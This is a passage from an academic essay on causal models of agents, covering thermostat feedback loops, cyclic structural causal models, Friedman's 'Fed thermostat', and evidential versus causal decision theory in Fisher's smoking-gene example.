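Compagno and Zennaro propose seven requirements for a model of an intentional agent and judge four approaches against them. One approach is their own operator, which sets the heater according to what the temperature would have been without the action. Another is the time-based model, in which the household reads the temperature at one moment and sets the heater at the next.

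| Requirement | Noise | Variable | Time-based | Their operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal grounding: an operator leads from a model of the untouched system to a model of the system with the agent | no | no | no | yes |
| State-awareness: the agent's behaviour depends on a state in the model | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Goal-directedness: the agent aims at a state in the model | no | yes | yes | yes |
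| Explaining data: the model accounts for dependencies that the untouched system lacks | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Discriminating intentions: the model separates intended effects from other effects | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Acyclicity: the graph has no loops | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Time-agnostic: the model works with data that have no dates | yes | yes | no | yes |

The table has no column for a policy such as H = 1 − W in a model without dates. Compagno and Zennaro discuss policies only in time-based models. Their ban on new inputs in a "well-behaved" mechanism change excludes this policy, because the heater's original mechanism had no inputs apart from noise. The ban is stricter than preventing loops requires, since Pearl's condition also prevents them but lets the heater respond to the weather.

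### Acting on an expected temperature

The loop arose because the household responded to the same temperature that its action produced. People usually turn on a heater because they expect to be cold otherwise. Let E be the temperature that the household expects if it leaves the heater alone. The arrows are now W → E → H → T and W → T, which form no loop. If the heater is normally off, then E = W. The household turns the heater on when E = 0, and the model reproduces the four rows.

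In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter use an omelette to distinguish a quantity before a decision from the corresponding quantity after it. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth that may be bad. The number of eggs in the omelette after the decision depends on the decision, so the cook can't observe it before deciding. The number before the decision is a different variable, which the cook can observe. In the looped model of the heater, T stands for both a quantity before the decision and a quantity after it.

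They also have a variable, called a mapping variable, for what would happen under each possible choice. For the heater, it has one value on cold days ("cold if off, comfortable if on") and another on warm days ("comfortable if off, too hot if on"). The household's choice determines which of the two temperatures occurs but doesn't affect the mapping, so the mapping can influence the choice without creating a loop. Nobody can observe a whole mapping, since only one of its outcomes happens, but people can learn about it, here by looking out of the window.

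Compagno and Zennaro say much the same in an appendix. Someone may turn on the heater on a sunny day because they expect to feel cold, and the weather matters only as evidence of what would happen without the action. On this account, an agent responds to an expected temperature, and adding a variable for that expectation doesn't create a cycle. Their "no" for acyclicity is correct for the graph they drew, but not for giving the agent a variable in general.

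Compagno and Zennaro could reply that nobody observes E, and that the modeller has to supply a mechanism for it. Their operator avoids this extra work by computing the expected temperature from a second copy of the model, but this requires assuming that the agent knows the true causal graph. If E is an ordinary variable, the household can also be wrong. If it expects cold on a warm day, it turns on the heater and the room gets too hot. Their paper excludes such mistakes.

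The "no" is harder to defend for influence diagrams, which they discuss together with intention variables. They cite *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), whose definition requires a graph without loops, as does the older definition that Heckerman and Shachter use. In such a diagram, an arrow from W to H means that the household knows the weather when it decides. The decision has no function until the modeller supplies a policy, which turns the diagram into an ordinary SCM without loops.

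### Keeping the house separate from the household

The requirement of causal grounding comes from a reasonable worry, raised by Compagno and Zennaro, that treating the agent as one more mechanism hides a difference between arrows. An arrow from the weather to the heater looks just like the arrow from the weather to the temperature, but only the first disappears if the household moves out.

The objection is reasonable for an intention variable added permanently to the graph, but not for a policy written as a mechanism change. The operation do(H = 1 − W) turns the model of the empty house into a second model and leaves the first one available. A different household might leave the heater on all year, which is do(H = 1) applied to the same original. This meets the formal requirement, which is for an operator that turns a model into a new one, where we can still reason about the original by itself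 and apply other operators to it.

The paper's appendix defines dynamic treatments, which are policies for models with time-indexed variables, as operators that generate a new model from an old one. The table marks time-based models "no", on the grounds that a policy fixed inside the agent's variables can't represent different actions on the same system. But that objection covers only one way of writing a time-based model, and the appendix gives another, in which the policy is an operator applied to the model.

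Pearl represents both situations in a single graph by adding a switch that acts on the heater. This switch is a forerunner of the regime indicator in the aspirin example. Its settings can change the function that determines the heater's state or fix that state at a constant. Weather and heater are independent while the switch is idle, but dependent when the household controls the heater. The temperature depends on them in the same way in both cases. A researcher can test all of this by collecting data before and after the household moves in.

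Compagno and Zennaro also place Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) among the approaches without causal grounding. Yet Dawid's indicator is meant to distinguish between regimes.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "observational". Dawid counts data from a household that sets its own heater as observational, because the analyst didn't set the heater. Compagno and Zennaro use the word only for quantities from a system with no agent acting on it. An indicator with three values would accommodate both definitions by distinguishing an empty house, a household that controls the heater and a researcher who controls it.

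The same separation appears in work on sequences of decisions. If the house retains heat, today's heating changes tomorrow's starting temperature, so the temperatures under a new heating strategy will differ from those on record. *Identifying Optimal Sequential Decisions* (2012) uses different symbols for the distribution under the strategy and the distribution under the observational regime, and warns against assuming they are equal.

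More recently, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) use one SCM to describe a learning agent's environment, then ask whether the agent should intervene at all, on which variables, and what it should observe first. These questions assume a model of the environment that can support many policies. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of the textbook *Causality*, Pearl (2013) even says that the main role of causal models is to evaluate actions and policies that nobody anticipated when building them.

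In an influence diagram, a decision has no function until somebody supplies a policy, so nothing in the diagram of Ward and colleagues represents a heater that everyone leaves alone. The modeller can add a policy of doing nothing, such as H = 0, but has to decide what counts as doing nothing.

A mechanism change has a limitation that the seven requirements don't mention. It gives one model of the empty house and another of the occupied house, but it doesn't connect them for a single day. To say that this room is warm now and would have been cold without the household, we need both courses of events in the same model. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) identifies a similar gap in Dawid's approach, which can't express the effect of treatment on the people who received it unless the model has a separate variable for the treatment that somebody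 intended. The twin model includes both courses of events, and this is a better argument for Compagno and Zennaro's operator than the mark for causal grounding. The heater example doesn't show this advantage, because if the heater is normally off, we can already work out from the weather whether the room would have been cold.

### Which requirements do the work

State-awareness, goal-directedness and the separation of intended from unintended effects are substantive requirements. They distinguish a household from a random switch, so it is fair to fault the noise approach for not meeting them. Causal grounding is also substantive, as far as it requires a description of the house that still holds when the tenant changes. But as worded, it also requires an operator, which is the kind of solution the paper goes on to propose.

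The "yes" given to Compagno and Zennaro's operator for goal-directedness is doubtful. Formally, goal-directedness requires the agent to make some desired state as probable as possible. But Compagno and Zennaro say the rule in their operator need not be optimal, so that it can also describe biased or irrational agents. An operator that accepts any rule doesn't guarantee that the agent achieves, or even approaches, a goal.

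In their simulation, the weather is cold half the time, and the unattended heater comes on at random half the time. The agent considers what the temperature would be without any action, turns the heater on if that temperature is below 0.5, and otherwise turns it off. The problem arises on cold days when the heater would have come on by itself, which make up a quarter of all days. The room would have been comfortable without any action, so the agent turns the heater off and the room is cold.

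No other rule based only on the unattended temperature can do better, because an unattended temperature of 1 may mean a cold day with the heater on or a warm day with the heater off, and these need opposite settings. The simulated data show the intended dependence between weather and heater, but not the always comfortable room in the paper's table. If the unattended heater is always off, the difficulty disappears, and the operator's rule gives the same settings as H = 1 − W.

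The requirement to explain data is reasonable, but it assumes that the original graph is right. If the graph is wrong, the dependence between weather and heater is a reason to correct it. Acyclicity is mostly a convenience, since the standard methods need it, and the heater can be modelled without a cycle once the model distinguishes the expected temperature from the actual one.

The requirement that a model be time-agnostic concerns the available data and has little to do with agents. It makes sense for a researcher whose data has no dates. But time-based models fail it by definition, and the only other requirement they fail is causal grounding. Compagno and Zennaro also make an assumption about time. They assume that the agent acts much faster than the background conditions change, so the weather is still the same when the heater comes on. If the weather has changed, they write, the modeller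 needs a time-based model.

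## A thermostat, where action and effect form a loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room (T) and switches the heater (H), which changes the temperature, so the graph contains the loop H → T → H. A household that expects to be cold acts on a forecast instead, so its action doesn't depend on its own result. A modeller can keep the thermostat's loop and read the equations as describing the state the room settles into, or remove it by indexing the variables by time, so that the temperature at one moment affects the heater at the next.

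### Keeping the loop

Suppose again that T = W + H, but now a thermostat turns the heater on when T is below 0.5 and off otherwise. On a warm day (W = 1), the only solution is that the heater is off and T = 1. On a cold day (W = 0), there is no solution, for the same reason as with the household's intention variable. If the heater is off, then T = 0 and the thermostat's rule requires it to be on. If the heater is on, then T = 1 and the rule requires it to be off.

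This happens because the rule jumps from one setting to the other. Many controllers instead respond in proportion to the error. Let T be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, D the number of degrees by which it would be above the target without any control, and H the contribution of the heating or cooling:

T = D + H
H = −kT

The gain k is the strength of the response. Substituting the second equation into the first gives T = D/(1 + k) and H = −kD/(1 + k). If k = 9 and D = 10, then T = 1 and H = −9. The temperature and the cooling determine each other, and only this pair of values satisfies both equations. The room stays one degree too warm because this controller cools only while there is an error. Raising k to 99 reduces the error to a tenth of a degree.

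If an electrician wires the controller backwards, so that H = T, the first equation becomes T = D + T. If D = 10, no temperature satisfies it, and if D = 0, every temperature does. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) use an equivalent pair of equations to show how a model with a loop can have no solution or many.

The condition that excludes such cases is unique solvability. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a set of its variables if the equations for that set have exactly one solution, for almost every value of the noise and every value of the variables outside the set. If this holds for every set of variables, Bongers and colleagues call the model simple. The proportional thermostat is simple: D and H fix T, T fixes H, and D alone fixes the pair. The on-off thermostat passes the test for the heater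 alone and for the temperature alone, but fails it for the two together. (In linear models, the test amounts to checking that a matrix is invertible, which here means that 1 + k is not zero.)

### What is lost without unique solutions

If a model has no solution, it implies no distribution of data, and if it has several, it may imply many different ones. An intervention can also remove a solution, as in this example from an earlier version of the theory by Bongers and colleagues:

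X₁ = X₂ + U₁
X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + U₂
X₃ = −X₁ + U₃

The variables X₁ and X₂ reinforce each other, and X₃ works like a controller that cancels the reinforcement. The solution is X₁ = U₁ + U₂ + U₃, X₂ = U₂ + U₃ and X₃ = −U₁ − U₂. But do(X₃ = 1) disables the controller and leaves X₁ = X₁ + 1 + U₁ + U₂, which has no solution unless U₁ + U₂ = −1. Fixing X₂ as well makes the model solvable again. The operation do(X₃ = 1) is well defined even when there is no solution. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) explains that this theory defines a model separately from the random variables that solve it, so an intervention always produces a model, even if that model has no solution.

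The graph also becomes unreliable without unique solvability. As Radford Neal observed, an intervention on one variable can then change another that no chain of arrows connects to it. Simple models avoid this problem, and their distributions for observations, interventions and counterfactuals are unique. They remain simple after an intervention or after the modeller builds the twin model.

Simple models also satisfy a version of the Markov condition, though in general a weaker one than models without loops satisfy. The proof replaces the mechanisms in each loop with their solution. For the thermostat with k = 9, this gives T = D/10 and H = −0.9D, which has no loop and produces the same data. But this version can give wrong results for interventions. If somebody unplugs the unit on a day when D = 10, the original equations correctly give T = 10, whereas the version without the loop still gives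 T = 1, because it has no arrow from H to T.

A modeller can also leave H out. The remaining equation, T = D/10, correctly gives the effect of any change in the weather, but somebody who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude from it that the house was very well insulated. An ordinary mechanism can hide a controller in this way, and the model remains correct until somebody interferes with the controller.

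### Unrolling the loop in time

The other approach gives every variable a date. Suppose the thermostat measures the temperature at one step and sets the heater for the next. On a cold day that starts with the heater off, the on-off rule produces:

| Step | Heater | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Every step now has exactly one solution, and the room alternates between cold and comfortable as long as the weather stays the same. So the looped model had no solution because this room has no steady temperature.

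The drawback is that the researcher needs repeated measurements and has to choose a time step. Compagno and Zennaro's four observations of the heater wouldn't work because they are undated. The choice of step also affects the results. If a researcher records averages over two steps, both the heater and the temperature will be 0.5 every time. These averages satisfy T = W + H but not the thermostat's rule, under which the heater is off when the temperature is 0.5.

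The proportional controller has a different problem. If D = 10, the looped equations have the unique solution T = 1. But if the controller sets H to −9 times the previous temperature at each step, the room starts at 10, falls to −80 and then rises to 730, moving further from 1 each time. If the controller instead moves H only 5% of the way towards −9T at each step, the temperature goes 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and so on towards 1. With steps of more than 20%, it diverges again. Unique solvability guarantees exactly one resting point, but whether the room reaches it depends on the dynamics, which the looped model omits.

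### When an equilibrium model gets interventions right

*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) derives looped models from equations for how fast each variable changes. At equilibrium all these rates are zero, and if the system is stable, the resulting equations have a unique solution. To find the equilibrium after an intervention fixes some variables, the modeller replaces those variables' equations and keeps the others. This works if the system is also stable after the intervention.

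So the equilibrium model gives the right answer if the room's temperature settles both before and after the intervention, and if the researcher waits until it has. It works for a window left open all day, but not for one opened for a minute. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to interventions that vary in time. Under certain conditions, its models describe a system's long-run behaviour even if the system never comes to rest, as might happen if somebody changed the thermostat's setting every evening.

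The modeller also has to keep track of which equation belongs to which mechanism. An integral controller keeps adjusting the heater until the error is zero, changing H at the rate −kT. At equilibrium, T = 0 and H = −D. If somebody then unplugs the unit, T will rise to D. A modeller who treats T = 0 as the mechanism of the temperature would wrongly predict that the room will stay on target. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes work by Denver Dash on this kind of error. Dash found that finding the equilibrium and then intervening often gives a different answer from intervening first, and recommended intervening first.

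Keeping track of the mechanisms avoids the mistake. The equation T = 0 came from the controller, so unplugging the unit removes that equation and leaves T = D + H with H = 0. If somebody instead holds the room at 5 degrees above target by force, the controller's equation becomes 0 = −5k, which is impossible. This is correct, because a controller of this kind would keep adding cooling until it reached its limit.

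Compagno and Zennaro object that linking an effect back to the action makes backward causation possible, but this objection fails for a thermostat. Bongers and colleagues point out that the processes behind such looped models have no loops in time, and that cycles appear when a modeller describes their equilibrium. Prices and quantities in a market are another example. In the thermostat model unrolled over time, no effect comes before its cause, and the looped equations describe only the equilibrium that the process reaches. The objection is stronger for data about single actions that never reach an equilibrium, because the looped equations then describe a state that nobody observed.

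### Good control hides causes

A researcher who doesn't know about the thermostat may try to work out the causes from the data. Suppose the controller cancels the disturbance except for a small error e:

H = −D + e
T = D + H = e

Let D have a standard deviation of 10 and e a standard deviation of 1, independent of D. In T = D + H, raising either D or H by one degree while holding the other fixed raises T by one degree. The correlations look very different:

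| Pair | Direct effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance D and temperature T | 1 | 0 |
| Heater H and temperature T | 1 | 0.1 |
| Disturbance D and heater H | −1 | −0.995 |

T and D have zero correlation because T = e and e is independent of D. The correlation of H with T is 1/√101, or about 0.1, because nearly all the variation in H cancels D. With 100 observations, a researcher could hardly distinguish that correlation from zero.

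Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually assume faithfulness, which is the converse of the Markov condition. It requires the graph to separate any two variables that are independent in the data. Here the graph has an arrow from D to T, but the two are independent. A method that assumes faithfulness would infer D → H ← T, because D and T are unrelated to each other but both are related to H. That graph implies that unplugging the unit would have no effect on the temperature, when in fact it would raise the temperature's standard deviation from 1 to 10.

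Feedback can make causal effects nearly cancel without precise tuning, so the usual defence of faithfulness, that effects cancel exactly only by a freak coincidence, is a good argument only for unrelated effects. The equations above do need precise tuning, since a controller that removed only 90% of the disturbance would leave a correlation of 0.71 between D and T. But if the thermostat's sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the proportional controller responds to the sensor's reading, the correlation is 0.74 for a gain of 9, 0.10 for a gain of 99 and 0.01 for a gain of 999. Anyone who wants good control will make the gain high, which also makes the correlation almost disappear. Bongers and colleagues note that the mathematical result behind the coincidence argument covers certain families of models without loops, and that they know of no such result for models with loops.

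Kennaway tested this in simulations. In the simplest one, an integral controller with a gain of 100 held a variable steady for 1,000 seconds against a slowly changing disturbance. The correlation between the disturbance and the controller's output was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable. The controlled variable has a direct causal link with both, but its correlation was 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance.

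Kennaway argues that collecting more data would not reveal these links. This is right for the output, because the error is proportional to the output's rate of change, and a bounded quantity has zero correlation with its own rate of change over the long run. The claim is too strong for the disturbance, because a long enough record would show that its correlation with the controlled variable is small but not zero. The model's equations imply that this correlation equals the standard deviation of the controlled variable divided by that of the disturbance. In the simulation, this ratio was 1/23.2, or 0.043, which matches the correlation in the data.

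A researcher who can measure the whole disturbance can compare days with the same D. On such days, T rises by one degree for every degree that H rises. But people seldom know everything that affects a room, let alone an economy. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the researcher could measure disturbances that made up 90% of the variance. The output plus the whole disturbance equalled the controlled variable, but the output plus the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with that variable.

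Faster measurements don't always help either. Kennaway reran the simulations with disturbances that changed ten times as fast as the controller could respond. The pattern of correlations changed, but it still didn't match the causal links.

### Looking for a controller

Experiments can reveal a controller, but their results can be misread. Putting a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat responds to the candle's heat by reducing the heating. Someone who noticed only that the furnace slowed down whenever a candle was burning might wrongly conclude that the furnace detects candles.

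Kennaway recommends a test devised by William Powers, who studied behaviour as a form of control. The researcher disturbs a variable in a way that ought to change it. If it hardly changes, a controller may be keeping it steady, and the researcher looks for something else that moved in the opposite direction. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to handle.

Intervening on the controlled variable itself is harder. Mathematically, do(T = 5) only cuts the arrows into T, but holding a real room at that temperature requires overpowering the heating system. The thermostat cancels any attempt that is too weak, and a strong enough one may push the controller into a state from which we can learn little about how it normally works.

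Compagno and Zennaro's method detects agents by looking for dependencies that the graph rules out, such as the one between weather and heater. Control can also remove dependencies that the graph leads us to expect, which gives the method a second sign to look for. The two signs together are stronger evidence than either alone, but neither distinguishes a thermostat from a person operating the switch.

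### Friedman's thermostat

The best-known economic example is Milton Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003). It compares inflation in the United States before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat.

Friedman explained this with the equation MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V the speed at which it circulates, P the price level and y output. To keep prices stable, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has to change M to offset movements in V and y. From 1988 to 1997, while velocity was rising, the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity then fell, the Fed let money grow by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout.

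Here, money corresponds to the heater, velocity and output to the weather, and inflation to the temperature. If the central bank controls inflation perfectly, money growth will have no correlation with inflation, even if money determines inflation. The blog post *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* credits the economist Nick Rowe with explaining this. Friedman's article doesn't draw this conclusion about correlations.

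The figures fit the story. St. Louis Fed (2005) reported a correlation of −0.3 between growth in a broad measure of money and growth in nominal GDP since 1991, and slightly negative correlations when it compared money growth with GDP growth one or two years later. It added that the short-run correlation depends on monetary policy and the demand for money. (Nominal GDP includes output as well as prices, so this is not quite the correlation Friedman's argument concerns.)

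Still, a correlation near zero can't show that money matters, because we would also see one if money had no effect on prices. Friedman's case rests more on the comparison between periods. Before the 1980s, the Federal Reserve let money growth fluctuate widely, and inflation fluctuated with it. In causal terms, this compares the same economy under two policies. The comparison is informative only if the rest of the economy worked roughly the same way in both periods.

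### Is a thermostat an agent?

A thermostat responds to the state of the room and brings about a particular temperature. Kennaway readily speaks of a controller's purpose, but doesn't apply the word to everything that keeps something in place. A nail can hold an object still, and a ball pushed up the side of a bowl will roll back, but neither uses a source of energy to oppose disturbances. This difference separates control from passive stability, but leaves open whether control is enough for intention.

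Von Wright would answer no. The lecture notes *Georg Henrik von Wright*, from a Hungarian university, set out the distinction he draws in *Explanation and Understanding*. The explanation that someone ran in order to catch a train can be correct even if they missed it. But "breathing quickened to keep the blood in chemical balance" is correct only if a lawlike connection exists between breathing and the blood. Von Wright calls explanations of the second kind quasi-teleological, because they refer to a goal but depend on a causal law. Explanations of a thermostat's behaviour are also of this kind. He calls explanations that look causal but don't depend on such a law "quasi-causal".

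A person who turns up the dial without knowing that the radiator is disconnected still does so to warm the room, even though the room stays cold. When a thermostat closes its switch in the same house, its purpose seems to consist only of what its designer wanted or what such devices normally do.

In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Ernst von Glasersfeld defends the opposing view. He divides Aristotle's notion of a final cause, the end for which something happens, into two components and argues that one of them breaks no rules of science. He connects this component with negative feedback, the kind of loop a thermostat uses. On this view, explaining a thermostat's behaviour by its goal is legitimate, and the explanation doesn't need the qualifier "quasi".

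Other critics question von Wright's account of people. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) argues that his pattern for explaining actions, which runs from what a person wants and believes to what the person does, is a causal law. *Teon teoria ja historiallinen selittäminen*, a Finnish essay from 2011, rejects von Wright's argument that intentions can't cause actions. It describes his idea of causation as manipulation as promising, and argues that the idea doesn't rule out causal explanations of human action. If these critics are right, dependence on a causal law doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a person.

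Compagno and Zennaro's operator doesn't separate them either. The agent in their heating simulation follows the thermostat's rule, except that it responds to what the temperature would be without the action, while a thermostat responds to the actual temperature. In a room that changes temperature slowly, these two temperatures are nearly the same whenever the heater has been off for a while.

The Federal Reserve differs more clearly from a wall thermostat in how its rule came about. Friedman asked why the Federal Reserve acquired its thermostat when it did. He doubted that its chairman, Alan Greenspan, could be the whole explanation, because central banks in several other countries improved at about the same time. He argued that central bankers changed their rule because they had given up a mistaken theory about money and adopted price stability as their main goal. A wall thermostat can't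 revise its rule in this way. If heaters started to cool rooms, it would keep switching them on in the cold until somebody rewired it. Under one causal definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour to such a change, so the agent here is whoever does the rewiring.

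## A smoker who may carry a gene for smoking

Unlike a thermostat, a person deciding whether to smoke can ask what causes the decision, and the answer affects what the decision is evidence of. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smoking would then be harmless, even though smokers got cancer more often. Smoking does cause cancer, but decision theorists still use Fisher's hypothesis because it gives a choice and an outcome a common cause.

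Suppose that half of all people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer strikes 60% of carriers and 10% of the others, whether they smoke or not. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | 400, of whom 240 get cancer | 100, of whom 60 get cancer |
| No gene | 100, of whom 10 get cancer | 400, of whom 40 get cancer |

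Of the 500 smokers, 250 (50%) get cancer, compared with 100 (20%) of the 500 non-smokers. In the causal graph Smoking ← Gene → Cancer, the intervention do(smoke) removes the arrow from the gene to smoking. If all 1,000 people have to smoke, 300 carriers and 50 non-carriers get cancer (35%). If nobody is allowed to smoke, the same 350 people get cancer.

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50
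P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The two calculations differ only in the probability that the person carries the gene. Seeing somebody smoke raises it from 50% to 80%, while making somebody smoke leaves it at 50%.

### Which figure should the smoker use?

Suppose someone would enjoy smoking and doesn't know whether they have the gene. They value the pleasure at 10 and cancer at −100. Evidential decision theory recommends the option that would be the best news. The risk of cancer is 50% given smoking and 20% given abstaining, so smoking comes out at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −20, and the theory recommends abstaining. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the choice. The risk is then 35% either way, so smoking comes out at 10 − 35 = −25 and abstaining at −35, and the theory recommends smoking.

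In the textbook *Causality*, Pearl defends the causal answer by distinguishing an act from an action. An act is behaviour seen from outside, which an observer can predict and treat as evidence about the person's motives. An action is seen from inside, by someone who is still deciding, so it isn't evidence of anything until it is carried out and becomes an act. Pearl's slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will* draw the two as different graphs, a "compelled act" that has causes and a "free act" that has none. They also repeat the textbook's rhyming advice that the evidence an act gives about its motives "should never be used to help one decide" whether to do it.

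Both figures are therefore useful. An insurer who learns that a customer smokes should put the risk at 50%. The customer, having decided to smoke and knowing nothing else about the gene, should do the same. But someone who is still deciding needs to know how much the choice affects the risk, and here it has no effect.

The 50% also comes from people who chose in their usual way. If all 1,000 people enjoyed smoking and reasoned causally, they would all smoke, and 35% of smokers would get cancer. The blog post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests that the intuition in favour of smoking may often come from a suspicion that the conditional probabilities are wrong for the person deciding. (They would also be wrong for someone who had already learned about the gene from their own desire to smoke.)

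### One formula for both theories

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of this dispute is misplaced. Evidential decision theorists calculate the value of an option x as

Σ_y P(y | x) · V(x, y),

where y ranges over the possible states of the world and V is the value of the result. Glymour and Meek let causal decision theorists use the same formula but apply it to a different event. One side conditions on smoking, the other on an intervention to smoke.

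To see how this works, add a variable I to the graph, with an arrow to smoking and no causes of its own. It stands for the intervention and can set smoking to either value. The only path from I to the gene is I → Smoking ← Gene, which has a collider in the middle. By the Markov condition, I is independent of the gene, so conditioning on I = smoke gives a cancer risk of 35%. No special kind of expected utility is necessary. (In a similar spirit, Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that we can treat the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.)

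According to a passage quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek think causal and evidential decision theorists have the same norms but disagree about "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making". Causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when somebody decides, and evidential decision theorists deny this.

The advice therefore depends on an unusual factual question, whether deciding is an intervention. The smoker should smoke if it is and abstain if it isn't. If they are unsure, and their confidence that they are intervening is the same whichever option they take, we can average the two cases. At 50% confidence, the risk is 42.5% if they smoke and 27.5% if they abstain. The extra risk is a loss of 15 and the pleasure is worth only 10, so they should abstain. They should smoke only if they are more than two-thirds confident that they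 are intervening.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock defended the interventionist reading of causal decision theory in 2016. He held that a causal model helps decision-makers state what they assume about causes and which question they are asking. He also extended the method to people with crystal balls or time machines, but considered only agents who are certain of a single causal model.

Foreknowledge can make an intervention informative about things it doesn't affect. In an example from Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could be the cause, and the condition is much more dangerous. Suppose one baby in ten has the condition, and a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is 100% if she intervenes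 not to smoke and 10% if she intervenes to smoke. The formula therefore favours smoking, although smoking can't change the baby's genes. The Markov condition permits her intervention and the baby's genes to be dependent here because the baby's weight is a collider whose value she already knows.

### Can a choice with causes be an intervention?

The smoker's decision comes between the gene and the smoking, so the graph is Gene → Decision → Smoking, with another arrow from the gene to cancer. The decision therefore fails Woodward's condition that no cause of an intervention may affect the outcome by another route. A decision based only on the price of cigarettes would meet the condition if the price had nothing to do with the gene, but we can't assume that every decision is made this way.

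In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz raises three objections to Glymour and Meek's proposal. The first is that an agent can have a real choice without being able to intervene in the technical sense. In ordinary language, anyone with a real choice is free to intervene. But a technical intervention must be independent of the action's other causes, so none is available if those causes fully determine the choice. Robots, for example, make decisions, and almost nobody thinks their choices are uncaused.

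Adding noise doesn't help. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the smoker's muscles sometimes move their hand towards a cigarette. The fluctuations are independent of the gene, so they count as interventions on smoking. But the smoker doesn't control them, so conditioning on them is a strange way to evaluate a decision.

Stern reconstructs a reply that interventionists can give, on which a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The smoker should then choose as if they were intervening, even if they are confident that the gene is influencing them. This preserves the recommendation but has a serious drawback, because either most of what people call choosing isn't genuine, or the smoker has to base the decision on an assumption they believe is false.

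In the slides, Pearl calls free will an illusion and doesn't ask readers to believe in uncaused choices. He asks how the mind produces the illusion, whether the distortion is harmless and what computational use it has. A plausible use appears in his *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014). Pearl writes that people often distinguish deliberative agents from reactive ones by their ability to work out an untried action's effects from a causal graph, which lets them handle new situations without retraining.

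On this reading, do(smoke) is a supposition, like Woodward's change in the moon's pull, and a smoker can suppose that they smoke while believing that the gene affects their decision. This supposition gives the effect of smoking, which causal decision theory needs. But the reading no longer supports Glymour and Meek's claim that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree only about whether an intervention occurs. The theorists also disagree about whether to evaluate an option by supposing it or by treating it as evidence.

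### When the smoker isn't sure of the model

The third objection, which Schwarz takes from Stern, applies even if the choice really is an intervention. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. On one, the intervention to smoke and cancer each have a probability of 90%. On the other, each has a probability of 10%. Both hypotheses treat the intervention and cancer as independent. But if the smoker intervenes to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and the probability of cancer rises from 50% to

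0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

Stern illustrates the same effect with two weather forecasters. One puts the chances of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai at 80% each, and the other puts them at 40% each. Both treat the two events as independent, and you have no idea which forecaster is right. Your initial probability for bad air should be 60%. If it then rains in New Orleans, you have reason to trust the first forecaster more, and the probability of bad air rises to two-thirds, even though neither event affects the other and they have no common cause.

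So the Markov condition can hold for the objective chances under every hypothesis without holding for the beliefs of someone who is unsure which hypothesis is true. Glymour and Meek need it to hold for the smoker's beliefs, because the smoker uses them to choose.

Stern earlier proposed calculating the value of each option under each causal hypothesis, then averaging the results using the probabilities the hypotheses had before the choice. In the example above, this gives a cancer risk of 50% either way. Schwarz points out that this remedy makes interventions unnecessary. If "has the gene" and "doesn't have the gene" count as the two hypotheses, ordinary conditional probabilities give a cancer risk of 60% under the first and 10% under the second, whether or not the person smokes, so the average is 35% without any surgery on the graph.

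Schwarz is right that this calculation makes sense without anyone intervening, but it still relies on causal assumptions. Keeping the probability of the gene at 50% while considering smoking has the same effect as cutting the arrow from the gene to smoking. The smoker also has to know that the gene should be held fixed. If smoking caused cancer through tar in the lungs, averaging over the amount of tar in this way would hide the danger.

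In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries a constraint on choice instead. On this view, a choice is genuine only if the objective chances immediately before it favour no option. Both hypotheses in Schwarz's example would then have to give intervening to smoke a 50% chance, so the choice couldn't be evidence for either. Stern calls the view roughly commonsensical, if naive, and doesn't say definitively whether we should accept it. It deals with the mathematical problem, but in Fisher's story the gene makes smoking four times as likely. If that influence persists until the moment of choice, the people in the story don't genuinely choose, and the theory can't be used to advise them.

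### Deliberating without a forecast

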